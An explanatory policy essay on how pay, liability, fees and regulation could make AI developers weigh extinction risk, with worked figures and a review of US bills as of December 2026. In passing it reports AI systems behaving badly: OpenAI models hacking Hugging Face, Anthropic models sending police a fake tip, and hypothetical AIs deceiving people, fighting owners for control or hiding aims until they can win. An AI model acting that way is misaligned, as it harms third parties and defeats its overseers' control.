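In the earlier example, a pause that takes 30% off a $10 million stake costs the holder an expected $2.35 million. The holder would favor the pause if skipping it cost them more than that now, or more than about $2.6 million later if people survive. A reward of the same size for pausing would work equally well. For all of Anthropic's owners together, an immediate charge for skipping the pause would have to exceed the $306 billion to $411 billion calculated earlier. If the pause took only 10% off the shares, a charge of $59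 billion to $79 billion would be enough.

### Cash for the people who judge the risk

Scholl's proposal is much cheaper. An AI company would pay cash instead of equity to the staff who judge whether its models are safe. An evaluator with $10 million in shares loses $3 million if a warning leads to the pause that cuts the share price by 30%, while one with $10 million in the bank loses nothing.

In the discussion after Scholl's post, one participant put the pay of a mid-level engineer at a large AI developer at $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity with cash for a thousand such people would cost around $600 million a year. But few employees evaluate risk, and doing the same for 100 evaluators would cost $60 million, which Anthropic spent on short-term computing in little more than a day in the third quarter of 2026. The real cost is probably higher,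 because an evaluator who takes cash gives up the chance that the shares will rise, and few people would have swapped an early Anthropic grant for its cash value at the time.

Some participants thought evaluators should own shares because this makes their warnings more credible. Suppose an evaluator examines 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous. An evaluator paid in cash raises the alarm about nine of the dangerous models and nine of the safe ones, so half of the alarms are right. An evaluator with a large stake raises the alarm only when nearly certain, which happens with four dangerous models and one safe one. Four out of five of these alarms are right, so executives have more reason to believe them, but the executives never hear about the other six dangerous models.

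Others thought this was backwards, because ideally the evaluator would estimate the risk and the company would then take the action it had already chosen for that level of risk. If executives listen only to people who have sacrificed a fortune, the company has a worse problem than how it pays its evaluators. The participant who raised the objection didn't expect AI companies to be ideal, but still favored cash on balance.

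Separate pay might also make colleagues trust evaluators less. Engineers are more likely to accept an expensive decision from someone they see as a peer, and evaluators on a different contract could look like outsiders. The company would have to define exactly who evaluates risk, and staff would find it harder to move between that work and other jobs. As Carlsmith noted when explaining his decision to accept equity, some good safety researchers might choose the better-paid work.

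A more basic weakness is that evaluators usually don't make the final decision. Paying them in cash changes what they lose by giving a warning, but an executive with $20 billion in shares still loses $6 billion by acting on it. Extending cash pay to everyone who helps make the decision would cover executives, but Anthropic's executives already own their shares. The proposal therefore makes honest warnings about a company's models more likely without making its executives more willing to act on them.

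One participant suggested paying evaluators nothing until they proved a danger, and then giving them a huge prize. Only people with savings or another source of income could afford to take such a job, and whoever provided that income might have their own interests. The evaluator would also have to prove the danger before it killed anyone, and this is hardest for the most important dangers.

### Windfall equity

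Another idea from the same discussion was "windfall equity", which would pay out only if the company, or the world, produced AI that was safe and massively improved people's lives. Like an ordinary share, it would pay nothing after extinction, but a pause would not necessarily reduce its payout.

Suppose an employee will receive a fixed $10 million if AI turns out well, whichever company builds it, and that AI turns out well whenever people survive. A pause that raises the chance of survival from 90% to 95% then raises the expected payout from $9.0 million to $9.5 million, whatever it does to the company's share price. The employee would still prefer to be paid sooner, so at a discount rate of 10%, a pause longer than about seven months would leave them worse off unless the payout grew with interest.

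If only the employee's own company can trigger the payout, employees would again lose money when their company pauses and loses the race. Someone would also have to decide whether the world had massively improved. A board controlled by people who hold windfall equity would be a poor judge, and a judgment made too early could lead to payouts for AI that later turned out to be dangerous.

The condition could even encourage riskier plans. Suppose a cautious plan gives people a 95% chance of survival, made up of a 40% chance of the massive improvement and a 55% chance that ordinary life continues. A faster plan gives a 90% chance of survival and a 60% chance of the improvement. The faster plan raises the expected payout from $4 million to $6 million but also doubles the risk of extinction, from 5% to 10%. An ordinary share would at least pay something if ordinary life continued. Windfall equity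 would work better if it paid for survival, perhaps as a fixed sum due in 20 years, though few employees would accept that in place of shares they could sell next year.

### Hanson's liability for near misses

A near miss is an incident that causes limited harm but shows that a far larger disaster could have happened. The victims can still sue, and the company can still pay damages. In *Foom Liability*, the economist Robin Hanson proposes using near misses to deter companies from risking extinction. "Foom" means an AI improving itself so fast that its owners lose control. For every such catastrophe, Hanson expects many similar failures that stop short of it, for example because someone notices the AI trying to hide its plans.

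Under Hanson's rule, developers would be strictly liable, as people who use dynamite or keep pet tigers are, because nobody knows how much care is enough. They would owe

D = (M + H) × F^N,

where H is the harm to the victims, and lawmakers choose M, a minimum amount, and F, a multiplier. N is how many of eight warning signs contributed to the harm. The AI might have been improving itself, acting as an agent, working on a wide scope of tasks, deceiving people intentionally, changing its values greatly, fighting its owners for control of itself, or stealing other people's property. The eighth sign is negligent monitoring by the owners.

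The table shows what a developer would owe for $1 million of harm if M is also $1 million.

| Warning signs | Damages if F is 3 | Damages if F is 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| 2 | $18 million | $200 million |
| 4 | $162 million | $20 billion |
| 8 | $13 billion | $200 trillion |

A court could apply this formula without estimating any probabilities, but it would still have to count the signs. The OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were acting as agents and could do a wide range of tasks. With F at 10, $1 million of harm would cost OpenAI $200 million if a court found only those two signs, and $20 billion if it also found negligent monitoring and theft. Both sides would have good reason to spend heavily on arguing over the other two.

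Hanson is less worried about extinction than many people in the field, and wants a policy that imposes little burden if the danger turns out to be small. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares and is far more pessimistic, said the rule might help if governments enforced it worldwide. Hanson later added that much of a large award should go to a far wider group than the victims, to keep people from seeking a small injury in order to collect an enormous payment.

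Since a start-up couldn't pay $20 billion, Hanson would also require developers to carry insurance. A reply with almost the same title, *foom liability*, says this at first seemed like a near-total ban on advanced AI, but later seemed preferable to a pause. It suggests that the most ambitious developers should insure against $10 billion to $100 billion in damages, because whoever has to pay would study the risk more carefully than politicians would.

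### Weil's punitive damages, with an example

The law professor Gabriel Weil would tie punitive damages to the size of the risk. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) describes a hypothetical AI system that runs a trial of a risky drug and tricks or pressures 100 people into taking part. Each suffers $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in all. The court finds that releasing the system carried a 0.2% chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion on average. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 victims would receive $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000.

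The $2 billion is the right amount if releasing the system was certain to end in such a lawsuit. If only one release in ten did, the developer would expect to pay $200 million for $2 billion of risk. Weil's fuller formula, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, corrects for this. In simplified notation, a victim's punitive damages are

N × (C/T) × (E/Ē).

N is the expected harm that nobody could compensate, C is the harm this victim suffered, and T is all compensable harm the developer's conduct was expected to cause. E measures how much preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and Ē is its average over all compensable injuries.

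The earlier developer is worth $1.5 trillion and has a 1% chance of causing $20 trillion of damage. After the company had paid out everything, $18.5 trillion would remain unpaid, so N in the formula is 1% of that, or $185 billion. If the same flaw has a 20% chance of instead causing a near miss that does $100 million of harm to a single victim, T is $20 million and C is $100 million. Because C is five times T, the punitive award after a near miss is five times N, or $925 billion, if E equals Ē.

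| | Owners' expected loss |
|---|---|
| From the disaster itself (1% × $1.5 trillion) | $15 billion |
| From punitive damages (20% × $925 billion) | $185 billion |
| Total | $200 billion |

The owners now expect to lose $200 billion, which equals the expected damage from the disaster. If the $50 billion precaution they refused earlier also prevents the near miss, it now saves them an expected $200 billion instead of $15 billion. An employee with $44 million in shares then avoids an expected loss of $5.9 million at a cost of $1.5 million.

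American courts wouldn't currently allow such an award. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, which victims of an AI failure could seldom prove. The award would also be 9,250 times the harm, and the Supreme Court wrote in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above nine times the harm would be constitutional. Weil thinks state courts could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness, and points to some precedents for high multiples. But Weil would prefer legislation, because developers need to know about the liability before they decide what to build.

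At $10 million per life, a one-percentage-point risk of human extinction has an expected cost of $830 trillion, so any realistic award would bankrupt the company. The threat of bankruptcy can still change the break-even loss, for example if a pause halves both a 10% risk of extinction and the chance of a near miss that would wipe out the shares.

| Chance of a ruinous near miss, if people survive | With the pause | Break-even loss |
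|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 5.3% |
| 10% | 5% | 10.2% |
| 20% | 10% | 15.8% |
| 40% | 20% | 28.9% |

The chance of a ruinous lawsuit would have to be just over 40% before the 30% pause made financial sense. Near-miss liability could easily make cheaper pauses financially worthwhile.

### Disputed probabilities, hidden incidents and disasters without warning

The award depends on numbers that nobody can check. If the jury put the chance of the $20 trillion disaster at 0.1% instead of 1%, the punitive damages would fall from $925 billion to $92.5 billion. At 10% they would be $9.25 trillion, six times what the company is worth. Each side would hire experts to argue for its preferred figure.

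Weil replies that every policy for reducing the risk needs an estimate of it, at least implicitly. A regulator has to make one before anything has gone wrong, whereas a jury can see how the system failed. This is a fair answer to someone who prefers regulation, but a weaker one to *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024), which argues that juries' estimates would vary wildly and ignore much of what experts know. A developer that can't predict what a jury will decide may decide that good lawyers are a safer investment than safety research.

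A large award also gives a developer a strong reason to conceal incidents. If half of all near misses stayed secret, the award in the example would have to double to $1.85 trillion to have the same effect, and the company couldn't pay it. Prompt reporting would therefore have to be compulsory, with rewards for employees who reveal what their employer has hidden. The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a group that oversees AI developers, began demanding such reports in October, after Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent police a fake tip. The group said it would not tolerate "delayed notification", according to *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026).

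Developers might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. They could train a model never to send fake tips or deceive patients, but do nothing about an aim the model would pursue only once it was powerful. The factor E/Ē is meant to deal with this. If preventing a particular injury reduces the larger risk only 40% as much as average, the award for that injury falls from $925 billion to $370 billion, so the developer gains less by preventing it alone. But a jury would find E even harder to estimate than the probability of disaster.

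Liability for near misses doesn't work if there are none. In the example, an award large enough to cover the whole risk exceeds the company's value once the chance of a near miss falls below about 12%. The owners would still buy the $50 billion precaution, but only if that chance were at least about 2.3%. Weil accepts that developers who don't expect warning shots may take far too much risk, but sees no strong reason to think warning shots are unlikely. People who expect an AI to conceal its aims until it can win do have such a reason, because nobody would have grounds to sue before then.

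### Payment before anything goes wrong

Ordinary liability insurance is useless against extinction, because an insurer could sell it for almost nothing, knowing that nobody would be left to claim. Soares therefore proposes that a developer pay everyone it endangers up front, in exchange for permission to take the risk. An airline could in principle do the same, paying a tiny amount to each person who lives under its flight paths.

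An AI developer that paid out its entire $1.5 trillion could give each of the 8.3 billion people alive about $180. If each valued their life at $10 million, that would buy permission to impose a risk of death of about 1 in 55,000. Hubinger's lower limit of 10% is more than 5,000 times as large, so the scheme would amount to a ban for anyone who shared that estimate.

People also differ in what they would accept. A commenter on Soares's proposal would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million today, but would refuse it at any price if they already had $50 million. If a developer needed everyone's consent, one person who refused at any price could stop it. Some authority would have to set a single price and a probability of death. Soares doesn't expect any country to manage this and instead advocates a government-enforced shutdown of AI development.

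Soares would let developers borrow against their future success, so a company could promise the world a share of profits that might never exist. Paying in shares can still change the company's incentive if the amount depends on the risk. Suppose a company must give away 10% of its shares when the risk of extinction is 10%, but only 5% if a pause halves that risk. The break-even loss then rises from 5.3% to 10.2%. A flat 10% charge would leave it at 5.3%, because the charge would reduce the company's stake by the same percentage with or without the pause.

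In Trout's version, the government would charge a fee for each large training run. An agency would estimate how much damage various disasters would do, and a survey of experts, including the developers' own, would supply the probabilities. For a run with a 0.1% chance of a $20 trillion disaster, a full fee would be $20 billion. Developers would pay before training, so the fee would work even if there were no near misses.

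To encourage honest answers, Trout would use a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Experts say what they think and predict what the others will say, and the method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than predicted. If 40% of experts say the risk is above 0.1%, but the average prediction was 25%, those who gave that answer earn a bonus. The method relies on people's tendency to think a view is more common when they hold it themselves. An expert's honest answer is therefore the most likely to earn a bonus, because it is the one whose popularity others are most likely to underestimate.

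A developer stands to gain billions of dollars by understating the risk, which could outweigh the bonus. Trout would therefore make the bonus much larger, ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee, and make sure that most of the experts are independent. A company would then gain by admitting how dangerous a big run is, because that raises its rivals' fees. The companies would all gain more by agreeing to say that it's safe, so Trout would fine collusion heavily.

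The fee would depend on how much computing a run used, adjusted for the efficiency of the training method. That would give developers a reason to train smaller models or wait, but it would reward care only if the survey also covered each developer's safeguards. Trout makes a similar complaint about nuclear power, where the government charged plants according to their maximum output, so operators couldn't lower the fee by running them more safely.

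For a related reason, Weil doubts that a tax on AI risk would work. A government can easily tax carbon dioxide because a ton does roughly the same damage whoever emits it, but nobody can measure the danger of a training run so directly. Weil would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, with more coverage for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer or its own investors to cover the risk couldn't release the model. Developers would therefore pay for the risk before any harm occurred, and a cautious outsider would have a say in the release. But an insurer would charge only for what courts might make it pay, so the requirement would do little to reduce the risk of extinction unless courts awarded punitive damages for near misses.

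Under Trout's proposal, the government would collect the fees and spend some of the money on safety research. When several developers contributed to the same project, the government would top up their contributions by a formula that favors broad support. For example, it would add $300 million if four companies gave $25 million each, but nothing if one company gave the full $100 million.

### Making developers pay for each other's disasters

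Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a developer causes a catastrophe and can't pay for all the damage, the other developers should pay the rest. The riskiest developers would owe the most, under a formula based on factors such as computing power and revenue from AI. US states have a similar arrangement for insurers. When one fails, the surviving companies help cover its policies.

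Suppose the developer in the $20 trillion example has rivals worth another $3.5 trillion. Its disaster could now cost the industry up to $5 trillion, a quarter of the damage instead of 7.5%. The rivals' expected loss would be $35 billion, so they could afford to contribute that much to the $50 billion precaution. Together with the $15 billion the precaution is worth to the developer's owners, this would just cover the cost.

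The rivals might also inspect each other's safety practices and share tools for controlling AI. Friedman compares this to the large law firms that insure each other despite competing for clients. An agreement between AI developers might need an antitrust exemption, which the same statute could provide.

A developer might become less careful if its rivals will pay for its mistakes. Friedman's main safeguard is that rivals pay only after the developer has lost everything, so its owners lose as much as they would if rivals paid nothing. That rule could destroy a developer close to an important safety discovery, so Friedman also considers using a fixed dollar threshold and treating the rivals' money as a loan that the developer must repay.

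Shared liability adds nothing if courts rarely hold developers responsible. It also can't cover extinction directly, because no company would be left to pay. It would help more if combined with Weil's punitive damages. If a near miss led to an award of $1.85 trillion, a company worth $1.5 trillion couldn't pay it all, but its rivals could pay the remaining $350 billion. They would therefore want the company to fix the flaw beforehand.

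### The power to stop a training run

A government can also forbid a dangerous training run, whatever the owners would gain from it. Officials can do this without putting a price on extinction or waiting for an incident. But they have to decide which runs are too dangerous, and they have less information than the developers.

Weil thinks regulators are badly placed to make these decisions. They may insist on precautions that achieve little, and they can't write rules that would make a very capable AI safe, because nobody knows how to build a safe one. Strict liability would at least give developers a reason to look for better methods. But Weil concedes that no set of rules would ensure safety "short of enforcing a global ban" on models above some level of capability. For someone who thinks the danger is great enough to justify such a ban, this is a reason to give regulators the power to stop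 training. A regulator also needs to know much less to enforce a limit than to prescribe a safe design.

The owners' incentives still matter, because the company must have more to lose by defying an order than by obeying it. If stopping would cut a $1.5 trillion company's value by 30%, defying the order would protect $450 billion, and a $1 billion fine would be a minor expense. The company would find it harder to treat prison sentences for its executives as a cost of business. The government could also cut off the company's computing power, which is difficult to hide because the hardware fills large buildings.

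Owners can also try to weaken the rules before they take effect. Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress that would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing over $1 billion of damage, or of leaving more than 50 people dead or badly hurt. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The damage and casualty thresholds are low, but "imminent" could exclude a 10% risk spread over a decade.

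Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft bill might make it harder to block a dangerous model than it is now, and that business interests seem to have won. Anthropic called the policies sensible and said it had advocated them since June. The break-even test predicts that a company's owners would want roughly this bill, but people who sincerely feared an overcautious regulator might have written the same thing.

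The draft would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. This resembles Scholl's cash pay and has a similar gap, because an evaluator who fails a model may not get the next contract. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that with only about five leading developers, the government could run the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. It also warns that a requirement to assess models before release is only as effective as the agency responsible for it. That agency would be the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would need enough staff to keep up with every new model.

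### What Congress was considering in December 2026

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September that the best guarantee of safety was to make the creators of AI liable for what they build. Existing law may not make them liable. The main US hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent acts on its own. Weil told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes for a person "and yet no one could be liable under current law", as Stanciuc reports.

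Two proposals from the autumn would fill part of this gap. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make developers and operators of AI agents liable for hacking under civil and criminal law (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Developers would be liable if they hadn't put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would go further by holding developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. It would also make it easier for third parties to sue, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu 2026).

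Under either proposal, as reported, a developer would owe damages only for harm it caused, not for a catastrophe that nearly happened, so the judgment-proof problem would remain. No US law yet imposes Trout's fee, Friedman's shared liability or anything like Soares's payments.

Direct regulation has advanced further. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In Congress, three bills would let the federal government block dangerous models, but none had become law by December 4. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get a license before releasing an advanced model. Trahan's FRONTIER Act prescribes the least of the three and contains no binding federal safety standards.

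The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, comes closest to creating a power to order a pause. It would let CAISI limit how fast a developer's models become more capable, or how much computing and other resources go into them. CAISI could also require people to stay in charge of AI research, and so could ban research that AI carries out entirely by itself. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models even before internal use. The bill would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. It also includes civil penalties and lets states adopt stricter laws (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

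The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt dangerous models almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed. Most of the Act's other measures, including the limits on growth in capabilities, would start 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, these measures would take effect in July 2028.
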